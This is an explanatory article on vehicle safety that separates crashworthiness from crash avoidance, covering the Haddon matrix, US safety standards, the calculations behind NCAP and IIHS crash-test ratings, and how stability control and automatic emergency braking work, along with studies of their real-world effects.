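# Crashworthiness and Crash Avoidance as Separate Dimensions of Vehicle Safety

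## Two ways a vehicle can be safe

Vehicle safety is usually measured by a rate, such as deaths per mile driven. Two cars can have the same death rate for different reasons. One may seldom crash, but its occupants often die when it does, while the other crashes often but almost everyone survives.

Specialists treat crash avoidance and crashworthiness as separate properties. *Crash avoidance* is the prevention of crashes by the vehicle, the driver or a system that assists the driver. *Crashworthiness* is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. In the mid-1990s a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sorted the features of a car into these two categories. Brakes, stability and good visibility help a driver avoid a crash or recover from an error. Size, weight, the way the body absorbs energy, and the belts and airbags strongly affect what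 happens to the people inside in a crash.

People who evaluate AI systems are interested in this distinction because a more capable system might fail less often but still do as much damage when it fails, and an overall failure rate would not show this. Crash testing suggests that evaluators could study the damage separately by causing the failure deliberately.

### The terms

Crash avoidance is also called *active* or *primary* safety, and crashworthiness is also called *passive* or *secondary* safety. The European Commission's *Vehicle Safety 2018* (2018) advises care with the term "active safety" because engineers also use it for devices that deploy, such as a hood that pops up to protect a pedestrian. Such a hood is active in the ordinary sense, but it does not help prevent the collision.

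The U.S. Code's *Title 49* defines crashworthiness as the protection a passenger vehicle gives its passengers against injury or death from an accident, and crash avoidance as "preventing or mitigating a crash". Congress added the second definition only in 2012. The word "mitigating" makes the legal term slightly broader than the everyday one. If a car brakes automatically and hits an obstacle at 20 mph instead of 40, the braking has made the crash much milder without preventing it. Under the statute, this is crash avoidance, but the European Commission lists crash mitigation separately. In crash statistics, the benefit appears as less harm per crash, just as a benefit from crashworthiness would. The distinction between crashworthiness and crash avoidance is useful, but some technologies fit partly in both categories.

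### One rate, two factors

An identity connects the two properties to the overall rate:

harm per mile = crashes per mile × harm per crash

The number of crashes appears once above the line and once below it, and so cancels. The identity therefore holds for any vehicle over any period, as a matter of arithmetic. Here it is for the two cars, with deaths as the harm and invented numbers:

| | Crashes per 100 million miles | Deaths per crash | Deaths per 100 million miles |
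|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 200 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Car B | 800 | 0.0025 | 2 |

These figures are plausible. When the National Academies committee was writing, the US death rate was 1.7 per 100 million vehicle miles, and there was about one crash every 209,400 miles, or roughly 480 per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have one crash every 16 years.

An engineer could bring either car down to 1 death per 100 million miles by halving its crash rate or its deaths per crash. But the two cars are not equivalent for a buyer. Suppose car A's crash rate is low mostly because its owners are cautious. A reckless driver who buys one and crashes as often as car B's owners do would face 800 × 0.01 = 8 deaths per 100 million miles. That is four times the rate among car A's current owners, and also four times what the same driver would face in car B.

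That worry is realistic. The National Academies committee cited three in-depth studies from the 1970s that found driver error or bad driving was the major factor in 60 to 90 percent of crashes, while vehicle faults, such as failed brakes, were the major factor in only 5 to 20 percent. It also noted that sports cars handle and brake unusually well but had some of the highest fatality rates of any vehicle class. Who drives a sports car and how they drive it evidently matter more than the car's engineering. A vehicle's design matters much more once a crash is under way.

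The Swedish traffic researcher Göran Nilsson uses a fuller version of the identity. As Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, puts it, the expected number of people injured is the product of three terms:

injured = exposure × (accidents ÷ exposure) × (injured ÷ accidents)

Exposure is the amount of travel, in vehicle miles or a similar unit. Nilsson calls the second term risk and the third consequence. Exposure matters because a country's road deaths can also fall when people drive less, even if its cars and drivers don't change. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a European guide to automated vehicles, last revised in May 2025, still uses the same three factors.

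Multiplying the two factors gives the total, but this does not imply that they are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one would give no information about the other. Nilsson stresses that speed, for example, affects both the risk of an accident and its consequences.

In another invented example, a car does half its miles on a slow road, where it has 200 crashes per 100 million miles and 0.002 deaths per crash, and half on a fast road, where it has 600 crashes per 100 million miles and 0.01 deaths per crash. The two roads have 0.4 and 6 deaths per 100 million miles, so the overall rate is 3.2. Averaging each factor separately gives 400 crashes and 0.006 deaths per crash, and multiplying these gives 2.4, which is a quarter too low. The error arises because three quarters of the crashes happen on the fast road, where crashes are also deadlier. The identity gives the right answer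 only if harm per crash means all deaths divided by all crashes, which here is 0.008.

Changes over time can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a manufacturer fits car B with a system that prevents 400 of its 800 crashes, and all 400 would have been parking-lot bumps in which nobody died. Deaths stay at 2, so deaths per crash double from 0.0025 to 0.005, even though the car protects its occupants in a crash exactly as well as before. Harm per crash, taken from traffic records, therefore measures crashworthiness only for a given mix of crashes.

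### Crash-injury research and the Haddon matrix

For a long time, almost everyone who worked on road safety tried to prevent crashes. That began to change with Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War who had survived a serious crash and could not understand why others had died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Small groups at Holloman Air Force Base, UCLA and Cornell took up the work and concluded that the human body, if properly packaged, could survive most of the impacts then killing people on the highways.

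This account comes from *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a late-1960s paper by William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some people at the time objected that crashes were too rare to be worth designing for. Haddon replied by counting crashes over the life of a car instead of per trip. He estimated that at least one car in five would be in a crash that threw someone against its interior hard enough to injure them, and that about one in thirty would injure or kill a pedestrian. By comparison, no one thought polio too rare to bother with, even though fewer than one in a thousand people who swallowed the virus before there were vaccines developed the clinical disease.

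The argument holds up well, but Haddon's early figures for the benefits look less secure. He reported preliminary estimates that energy-absorbing steering columns were cutting deaths and injuries among drivers by 70 to 80 percent. Decades later, according to the National Academies committee, NHTSA estimated that individual crashworthiness standards had reduced occupant deaths by between 0.33 and 4.4 percent, and the safety researcher Leonard Evans put the combined effect at about 11 percent, which is still a great many lives. The two sets of figures do not have quite the same base, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the early ones were optimistic.

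Haddon divided the problem into three phases. In the pre-crash phase, drunk driving, tire blowouts and bad roads raise the chance of a crash. In the crash phase, the design of the car and the roadside determines whether anyone is hurt and how badly. In the post-crash phase, the quality of emergency care determines whether survivors of the crash live or die. He later made a grid of these phases and the kinds of factor at work in each. This grid, the Haddon matrix, is now a standard tool for analyzing injuries of all kinds. The version below draws its entries from Haddon's paper, SafetyLit (an index of injury research), Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, and a similar grid by the European Commission.

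| Phase | People | Vehicle | Physical surroundings | Social surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Skill, vision, attention, sobriety | Brakes, tires, lights, speed of travel | Road condition, darkness, glare | Attitudes to drunk driving and speeding |
| During the crash | Belt use, tolerance of crash forces | Crashworthiness: energy-absorbing structure, airbags | Fixed objects near the road, guard rails | Enforcement of belt laws |
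| After the crash | Early access to care | Fuel tanks that do not leak, automatic crash notification | Speed of ambulances, safe access to the site | Training standards for ambulance crews |

Crashworthiness occupies a single cell of this grid, while the causes of crashes spread over the whole top row, which includes the driver, the road and local habits as well as the vehicle. This partly explains why researchers have found a model's crashworthiness much easier to measure than its contribution to avoiding crashes.

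### The federal standards

American vehicle law covers both crash avoidance and crashworthiness. In Title 49 of the U.S. Code, Congress defines "motor vehicle safety" as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents resulting from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA carries out this mandate through the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance levels and are numbered by type.

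The standards in the 100s deal mainly with crash avoidance. NHTSA's *Quick Reference Guide (2010 Version) to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2011) lists among them rules on brakes (No. 105), lamps (No. 108), mirrors (No. 111) and electronic stability control (No. 126), which brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car on the path the driver is steering. The 200s deal with crashworthiness, including head restraints (No. 202a), door locks (No. 206), occupant protection in a crash (No. 208), side impacts (No. 214) and roof strength (No. 216a). No. 209, a crashworthiness rule on seat belts, was the first standard to take effect, on March 1, 1967.

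Most of the 300s concern leaking fuel and fire, which Haddon placed in the post-crash phase, so the 100s, 200s and 300s roughly match his three phases. One exception is No. 118, on power windows, which is grouped with the crash-avoidance standards although its purpose is to keep windows from killing or injuring people who operate them by accident.

NHTSA can revise one group of standards without reopening the other. When it began adapting its rules to self-driving vehicles, it addressed the crash-avoidance standards in a May 2019 notice and limited a later proposal, NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), to the crashworthiness standards. The agency divides its research the same way. Its crashworthiness program studies restraints, crash dummies and how vehicles deform, while the projects in NHTSA's *Crash Avoidance* cover collision warnings, automatic braking and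 communication between vehicles. Crashworthiness research had priority for decades. The National Academies committee attributed this to the close tie between a vehicle's design and its crashworthiness, and to the difficulty of isolating what the vehicle contributes to the chance of a crash.

### The testing bodies

Minimum standards do not help a buyer choose between two cars that both meet them. NHTSA has therefore published comparative crash-test results since the 1979 model year, through its New Car Assessment Program. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers, runs its own crash tests. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and Haddon, its president from 1969, oversaw its change from supporting other people's safety work to being an independent research body. Euro NCAP, which dates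 from 1997 according to its *Contact us*, assesses new vehicles sold in Europe. It is backed by several governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance groups, and it now scores cars by stage, from before a crash to after it.

The Monash University Accident Research Centre in Australia rates used cars using records of real crashes. Its latest ratings, described in Monash University's *2025 Used Car Safety Ratings reveal safest second-hand vehicles* (2025), are based on police-reported crashes in Australia and New Zealand from 1987 to 2023, involving 9.5 million vehicles and 2.6 million injured people. The overall rating combines protection of the driver, protection of other road users and the ability to avoid a crash. The center found that, among drivers who crashed, those in 2023 models had on average a 43 percent lower risk of death or serious injury than those in vehicles built in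 2001. That figure measures only harm per crash, so it does not show whether the newer cars crashed more or less often.

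## Why occupant protection can be tested apart from handling and speed

In a crash test, a laboratory tows a car into a barrier at a set speed, and dummies inside record the forces that occupants would have felt. The car's handling and acceleration may affect how often it crashes on the road, but they don't affect the test. Testers can therefore study crashworthiness by itself, although they need further assumptions to infer the safety of real people from the dummies' readings.

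### One frontal test

On April 8, 2025, a laboratory in East Liberty, Ohio, crashed a new Nissan Murano SUV into a wall for NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program. *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Frontal Barrier Impact Test* (Shultz, 2025) documents the procedure. Technicians filled the fuel tank with a solvent instead of gasoline and added ballast, which brought the loaded car to 2,144 kilograms. They belted a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman (5th percentile) into the seat beside it.

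The car hit the rigid wall head-on, across its full width, at 56.66 km/h, close to the target of 56.3 km/h (35 mph). Sensors recorded 102 channels of data, 47 from each dummy and 8 from the car, while high-speed cameras filmed at 1,000 frames per second. The front and knee airbags inflated, and the belts tightened. The car then bounced back about 1.8 meters, so its velocity changed by slightly more than 35 mph during the impact. This change, called *delta-v*, is a standard measure of crash severity.

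The impact shortened the front of the car by 447 millimeters. If the car had slowed evenly over that distance, its deceleration would have been about 28 times gravity (28 g). Much of crashworthiness consists of using that distance well. The front has to fold while the compartment keeps its shape, and the belts and airbags have to start slowing the occupants before they reach the dashboard.

### From a reading to a star rating

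NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) gives formulas for turning these readings into stars. For the head, the reading is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which reflects both how hard the head decelerates and for how long:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in g and time in seconds, and the analyst uses whichever interval of up to 15 milliseconds gives the highest HIC. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies HIC by about 5.7. The driver dummy's HIC was 186, the same as a steady 43 g for 15 milliseconds would produce.

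A risk curve converts HIC into the probability of a serious head injury, meaning level 3 or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale:

P(head) = Φ((ln HIC − 7.452) ÷ 0.740)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For the driver, the expression in brackets is −3.01, which gives a risk of 0.13 percent. At a HIC of 700, the threshold Shultz lists for both dummies, the risk would be 11 percent.

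For the chest, the reading is D, the number of millimeters by which the crash compresses the dummy's chest. Researchers derived the curve from sled tests on cadavers, which they then related to the dummy's response:

P(chest) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(12.597 − 0.05861 × age − 1.568 × D^0.4612))

NHTSA sets the age at 35, roughly the average for drivers. The driver's reading of 17.3 mm then gives a risk of 0.9 percent.

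There are similar curves for the neck and thighs. NHTSA treats injuries to the four regions as independent events, so it multiplies the chances of escaping each one and subtracts the result from 1. These are the figures for the Murano, calculated from Shultz's readings:

| | Driver's reading | Driver's risk | Passenger's reading | Passenger's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (HIC) | 186 | 0.1% | 373 | 1.9% |
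| Neck (an index of force and bending) | 0.24 | 6.0% | 0.62 | 11.9% |
| Chest compression | 17.3 mm | 0.9% | 15.1 mm | 1.1% |
| Thigh force, worse leg | 2,058 N | 0.9% | 1,913 N | 1.3% |
| At least one of these injuries | | 7.8% | | 15.6% |

The two occupants' average risk is 11.7 percent. NHTSA divides this by a baseline of 15 percent, about the average for 2007 and 2008 models, to get a relative risk of 0.78. A car needs a relative risk below 0.67 for five stars and below 1.00 for four, so these readings give a four-star rating in the frontal test.

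The probabilities are likely better for ranking cars than for literally forecasting injuries. The neck formula gives a 3.8 percent risk of serious injury even when there is no load on the dummy's neck. The thigh formula also has a minimum above zero, though a smaller one, so no car can score below about 4 percent, which is roughly half of the Murano driver's total.

### The argument for independence

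The case for treating such a score as a measure of protection alone runs as follows:

1. The tester imposes the crash, fixing the speed, angle and obstacle in advance.
2. The car's engine power, steering and tires cannot change that crash, and neither can a driver.
3. Better handling or acceleration therefore cannot raise the score.
4. The score depends only on what happens to the car and the dummies in the crash.
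5. The score therefore measures how well the car protects its occupants, and nothing else.

The argument holds through step 3. With racing tires and twice the horsepower, the Murano would still have hit the same wall at 35 mph. The engine's power could not change the score, but the engine and wheels matter as physical objects. An engine is a large lump of metal that hardly crushes, so a heavier one could raise or lower the score.

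A crash-avoidance system can improve a vehicle's NHTSA rollover rating but not its frontal rating, because the tester imposes the crash in the frontal test. NHTSA estimates the chance that a vehicle will roll over in a single-vehicle crash from its width, the height of its center of gravity, and whether it tips up in a sharp steering maneuver on a test track. For a vehicle of typical proportions, the formulas give a risk of 12.4 percent if it does not tip up and 14.6 percent if it does. NHTSA expected electronic stability control, a crash-avoidance system, to eliminate nearly all of these tip-ups.

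Step 5 is more doubtful, at least if "protects its occupants" means protecting real people in real crashes, because the tested crashes must then resemble those on the road and the dummies must resemble people. And if a restraint relies on sensors that detect a crash before it happens, the score also depends on the phase before the crash.

### Crashes that the tests leave out

A testing program can run only a few kinds of crash. In NHTSA's frontal test, a vehicle hits a wall, which the agency compares to a head-on crash between two similar vehicles, each traveling at 35 mph. NHTSA tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles within 250 pounds of each other. The wall also spreads the load across the whole front of the vehicle, while many real crashes involve only one corner.

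In 1995 IIHS began its first frontal test, a 40 mph impact across 40 percent of the car's width. Eventually almost every new model earned the top rating of "good", but people in these cars still died in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that crashes with a smaller overlap accounted for about a quarter of the serious frontal crashes in good-rated vehicles. In 2012 IIHS therefore added a test in which only 25 percent of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, again at 40 mph. This impact largely misses the main structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes. According to Automotive Fleet, 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterward.

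The new test hit only the driver's side. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016), and the others ranged from acceptable to poor.

On one side of the Toyota RAV4, a visible extra piece tied the outer bumper to the main structure. The Subaru Forester looked the same on both sides, but the barrier pushed much further into the passenger's side. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* quotes IIHS's explanation that the manufacturer had probably used a different material, or a few more millimeters of it, only on the driver's side.

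A further check suggests that this was a response to the test. IIHS also ran its older, 40 percent test on the passenger's side of two vehicles, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, told Just Auto that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries with right-hand-drive cars run the older test on the side where American passengers sit. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides. When IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, none of the vehicles it tested had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Mueller thought some manufacturers had paid attention to the earlier research.

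Handling and speed still don't belong in the score. The driver-side rating was accurate for driver-side crashes, and a more agile SUV would have done no better. But a high score did not guarantee protection even in the same crash on the passenger side, so a single test cannot measure crashworthiness in general. Oblique crashes, which throw the occupant forward at an angle, are another gap. People still die in them in cars with belts and airbags, so NHTSA has been developing a test procedure for them.

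### Dummies and people

People vary far more than crash-test dummies do. NHTSA's formula for chest injury includes age, for example, but the rating is always calculated for age 35. Using 65 instead raises the Murano driver's calculated risk of serious chest injury from 0.9 to 5 percent for the same chest compression.

The tests have a larger gap in how they represent women. The only female dummy in the Murano test was a very small one in the passenger seat. NHTSA derived some of this dummy's risk curves from the male dummy's, scaling chest compression by 0.817, the ratio of the two chest depths, and thigh force by 0.68. In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, Fu and Lee (2022) object that such a dummy represents only about 5 percent of women and that scaling ignores differences in how men's and women's bodies respond to a crash.

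A dummy's design can also affect test results. Euro NCAP's side tests use a dummy called WorldSID, whose arm can press on its top rib. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that a minor change in the arm's position can double the rib's deflection from about 20 to 40 mm, raising the estimated risk of chest injury from 0 to 50 percent. Manufacturers have responded with measures that lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib, but these may not protect a real person. Euro NCAP now allows an alternative assessment of that rib if the manufacturer can show, using computer models of the human body, that the arm's position would not endanger a real occupant.

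In 2026 Euro NCAP widened the range of bodies and speeds in its frontal tests. A full-width test at 35 km/h (22 mph) replaced one at 50 km/h, partly because many injuries, especially to older people, happen in fairly mild crashes. The new test has a small female dummy in the driver's seat. Manufacturers also run sled tests, which reproduce crash forces without destroying a car, some with a dummy the size of a very large man. Simulations cover further combinations of body size and speed. A belt stiff enough for a heavy man in a fast crash may press too hard on a small woman in a slow one, so the wider range rewards restraints that adapt. It also makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one body at one speed, though it does not remove the problem, since each result still depends on a dummy or a model.

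### Restraints that act before the impact

Some newer cars use sensors to detect an unavoidable crash and prepare for it. Ellway and colleagues mention systems that trigger the restraints or lower the car's ride height just before a side impact. The sensors may be the same ones the car uses to avoid crashes.

If the sensors are off during the test, the score understates the protection the car would give on the road. If they are on, the score partly reflects how well the car can detect a barrier on a test site, which may be easier than detecting a truck at night. The tester still controls the speed and the obstacle, so engine power and cornering remain irrelevant, but crash avoidance and crashworthiness now depend on the same sensors.

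Euro NCAP already faces this problem with pedestrians. In all 111 vehicles with pop-up hoods that it had evaluated, contact with the pedestrian triggered the hood. A signal from the driver-assistance sensors could also raise the hood earlier. Ellway and colleagues say that Euro NCAP wants evidence that such a system will detect pedestrians even in very difficult cases, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Its existing tests of automatic braking do not provide enough assurance of this, and it plans updated procedures for 2029.

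Euro NCAP sets the speeds in its pedestrian-impact tests without regard to driver-assistance functions, so a car that would have braked before hitting someone is not tested at a lower speed. In this case, impact protection and crash avoidance are independent partly because the testers choose to keep them separate.

### Do better scores mean fewer deaths?

If crash tests measure occupant protection, people in better-rated cars should be less likely to die in similar crashes on the road. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) checked this for five IIHS tests, using US records of fatal crashes from 1999 to 2024. For each test, it compared deaths per registered vehicle between vehicles rated good and all lower-rated vehicles, counting only deaths in the matching kind of crash.

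| IIHS test | Lower death rate in good-rated vehicles, belted occupants | Lower death rate in good-rated vehicles, unbelted occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (40%) | 19% | 44% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 20% | 25% |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 3% | 16% |
| Side impact | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% |

All the effects are in the expected direction, but they are hard to interpret. Deaths per registered vehicle also depend on how often vehicles crash, so cautious owners would make a model look more crashworthy than it is. The larger effects for unbelted people are also suspicious, because the tests use belted dummies. Belt use was lower in vehicles with worse ratings, and registration records do not show who wears a belt, so those vehicles would have more unbelted deaths per registered vehicle even if they were equally protective.

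Earlier studies that adjusted for factors such as driver age and vehicle weight found a similar pattern, and the evidence was strongest for the side test. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, found that drivers of vehicles rated good had a 70 percent lower risk of death in side crashes than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 percent for those rated marginal.

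The frontal results are weaker. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, studied collisions between a good-rated and a poor-rated vehicle of the same type. In head-on crashes, the odds of dying were 74 percent lower for the driver of the good-rated vehicle, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 91 percent. Across all crashes, the odds were 34 percent lower, but the interval included no effect. Death rates for vehicles with the two middle ratings did not always fall between those for good and poor ones.

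IIHS found in 2023 that drivers of vehicles rated good in the driver-side small-overlap test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The difference should be larger in the type of crash the test reproduces, since the study covered frontal crashes of every kind. The 3 percent figure for the passenger-side test is close to zero, but Schumacher and colleagues counted deaths among everyone in the front row, including drivers, and a stronger passenger's side would probably do little to protect a driver.

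Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, estimate that the improvements saved 48,352 lives, assuming that the share of good-rated vehicles would have stayed at its starting level without the IIHS tests. That assumption seems to give the tests too much credit, because federal standards and NHTSA's ratings were also pushing manufacturers to improve, though the researchers tried to allow for this by limiting the comparison to vehicles with certain safety features.

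The results are least encouraging for NHTSA's star ratings. Fu and Lee studied 14,762 drivers in 7,381 two-vehicle crashes in Maryland from 2015 to 2020, all in passenger cars from model years 2011 to 2020. Compared with men in cars rated three stars or fewer overall, men in four-star cars had 44 percent lower odds of severe injury, and men in five-star cars had 34 percent lower odds. For women, the average reductions were close to zero. The reductions were larger for side-impact stars. In crashes on the driver's side, the odds in five-star cars were about two-thirds lower for men and 37 percent lower for women.

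The contrast between men and women may be partly an artifact. The comparison group, drivers of cars with three stars or fewer, had only 434 people. Fu and Lee's model also has no separate term for the driver's sex, so if women were more likely than men to suffer severe injuries in every kind of car, the model would show this as a smaller benefit from stars for women. Fu and Lee also could not account for the difference in speed between the two vehicles or for the drivers' height and weight.

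Effects of any size have also become harder to find, because cars now differ less in the tests. In NHTSA's frontal tests, the driver's calculated risk of serious injury ranged from 10 to 62 percent for 1995 models and from 9 to 24 percent for 2008 models.

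## Why crash avoidance depends on the vehicle's competence

In a frontal crash test, the laboratory makes sure that the car hits the wall, but a crash avoidance test must allow the car either to crash or to avoid crashing, because that is the result being tested. The result depends on how well the car and its driver notice, judge and respond to a danger. Two common systems, electronic stability control (ESC) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), take over parts of that work.

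### How stability control works

A car skids when its tires cannot supply the sideways force that the driver's steering demands. ESC catches the skid early by repeating the following steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the steering angle and the speed of the wheels. From these, a computer calculates the intended yaw rate, which is how fast the car should be rotating, seen from above.
2. A gyroscope measures the actual yaw rate.
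3. The computer compares the two. A car that rotates too slowly is running wide because its front tires are sliding (understeer). A car that rotates too fast is starting to spin because its rear tires are sliding (oversteer).
4. ESC brakes one wheel. Against understeer it usually brakes the rear wheel on the inside of the bend, which pulls the nose inward. Against oversteer it brakes the front wheel on the outside, which pulls the nose back out.
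5. If necessary, ESC also cuts the engine's torque, which slows the car and leaves the tires more grip for cornering.

A standard textbook formula for the first step is:

intended yaw rate = v × δ ÷ (L × (1 + v² ÷ c²))

Here v is the car's speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, L is the distance between the axles, and c is a constant that reflects the car's built-in tendency to run wide. For a car with L = 2.8 meters and c = 25 meters per second, traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph) with its front wheels turned 3 degrees, the formula gives 13 degrees per second. If the gyroscope reads 8, the car is understeering, and if it reads 20, the car is starting to spin.

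ESC cannot give the tires more grip than the road surface allows. Rotating at 13 degrees per second at this speed takes a sideways acceleration of nearly 0.5 g, which tires can easily supply on a dry road. On packed snow they might supply only 0.3 g, which would limit the car to about 8 degrees per second. The car will then run wide of the driver's intended path, although ESC will slow it and probably keep it pointing forward.

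The driver also has to steer in a sensible direction. Viano, Parenteau and Teoh (2024), in *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts*, caution that impaired drivers who steer badly may not benefit from ESC.

### What stability control did to crash rates

The main US evaluations compared models that gained ESC with earlier versions of the same models. Viano and colleagues summarize the results of Charles Farmer of IIHS and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA:

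| Reduction with ESC | Cars | SUVs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crashes (Dang) | 35% | 67% |
| Single-vehicle crashes (Farmer) | 33% | 49% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes (Dang) | 30% | 63% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes (Farmer) | 53% | 59% |
| Fatal multi-vehicle crashes (Farmer) | 25% | 32–37% |

These are very large effects for one device, but Farmer's estimate for all crashes was only 7 percent because most crashes do not begin with a skid.

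Viano and colleagues looked at crashes into poles and trees, which often follow a loss of control. They compared vehicles from model years 1990–2002, before electronic stability control was common, with those from 2010–2020, when nearly all vehicles had it. Deaths per registered vehicle fell by 65 percent in pole crashes and 60 percent in tree crashes.

ESC was probably not the only cause of the improvement. The number of people in pole crashes, per registered vehicle, fell by 36 percent, while the number with serious injuries fell by 76 percent, so the risk of serious injury for someone in a pole crash fell by about 62 percent. The later cars were also more crashworthy, and their better structures and airbags could explain much of this drop in risk. ESC may still have contributed by keeping cars from sliding sideways into poles, because the side of a car has little structure between the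 pole and the occupant. The rate of side impacts with poles fell by 85 percent, compared with 39 percent for frontal impacts.

In 2007, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 126, which made ESC compulsory. The rule covered 55 percent of vehicles built in the year from September 2008 and all vehicles built from September 2011. Manufacturers moved faster than the rule required, and essentially all new light vehicles had ESC by the 2009 model year, according to Viano and colleagues.

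### How automatic braking works

ESC responds to what the car is already doing, but AEB has to anticipate a collision. Its work also breaks down into steps, which IIHS's *How Cars Can Avoid a Crash* describes in outline:

1. Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect something ahead.
2. Software classifies it, for example as a car, a pedestrian or a harmless sign above the road.
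3. The software estimates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing.
4. If that time gets too short, the system warns the driver and usually primes the brakes.
5. If the driver does not respond, the system brakes. Many systems also add force when the driver brakes too gently.

Crash avoidance depends heavily on timing. Suppose a car traveling at 45 mph (20 meters per second) approaches a stopped vehicle, and its driver does nothing. The car's automatic braking system takes half a second to go from detection to full braking, during which the car covers 10 meters. The car then slows at 8 meters per second squared, a realistic rate on a dry road. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v² ÷ 2a, or 25 meters here. If the distance d left when full braking begins is shorter than that, the car hits the vehicle at a speed of √(v² − 2ad).

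| Distance at detection | Distance left for braking | Result | Share of the original kinetic energy at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | Stops 5 m short | 0% |
| 30 m | 20 m | Hits at 20 mph | 20% |
| 20 m | 10 m | Hits at 35 mph | 60% |
| No detection | — | Hits at 45 mph | 100% |

Detecting the other vehicle half a second earlier reduces a 35 mph impact to 20 mph, and detecting it another half second earlier turns the crash into a near miss. The same improvement in sensing can therefore prevent one crash and only make another less severe.

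AEB could brake even earlier, but it would then often brake unnecessarily, because two seconds before a possible collision most drivers are about to brake or steer away themselves. A system that predicts crashes more accurately can brake sooner without causing more false alarms.

### Which kinds of performance help

A car that gets better at sensing, prediction or control will usually avoid more crashes. Human drivers rely on the same abilities.

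In showrooms, "performance" often means power and top speed, which are not part of the steps above. Doubling the power of the car in the example would not change any row of the table. But if the driver used the extra power to travel at 67 mph, the car would detect the stopped vehicle at 40 meters and hit it at 50 mph instead of stopping short. Power occasionally helps a driver avoid a crash, for instance when merging, but it also makes it easier to get into dangerous situations, which fits the poor fatality record of sports cars.

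Good brakes and tires help because they shorten the last part of the sequence. Low weight may help as well. In the largest study of AEB, the system was about 4 percent more effective for every 1,000 pounds less in a vehicle's rated loaded weight. But heavier vehicles also differ in type and use, so weight itself may not be the cause.

### Automatic braking and rear-end crashes

*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Automakers pool their data with NHTSA through PARTS.

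The records did not show how far each vehicle had traveled, so PARTS used a method called quasi-induced exposure. AEB should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front, but it should have little effect on whether someone else hits the car from behind. The second kind of crash can therefore stand in for the amount of driving:

| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 |
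| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 |

Dividing the first column by the second gives 0.32 with AEB and 0.76 without it. The ratio of these figures, the odds ratio, is 0.42, which implies a 58 percent reduction. PARTS estimates a smaller reduction of 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50 percent, after adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and weather, and because newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons.

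The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars with AEB braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a separate analysis using vehicles' actual mileage found a 50 percent reduction, compared with 48 percent from the crash-based method.

The reduction in insurance claims is much smaller. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, found 13 percent fewer property damage claims for cars with AEB. The two results are compatible because property damage claims also cover many crashes that AEB is not designed to prevent.

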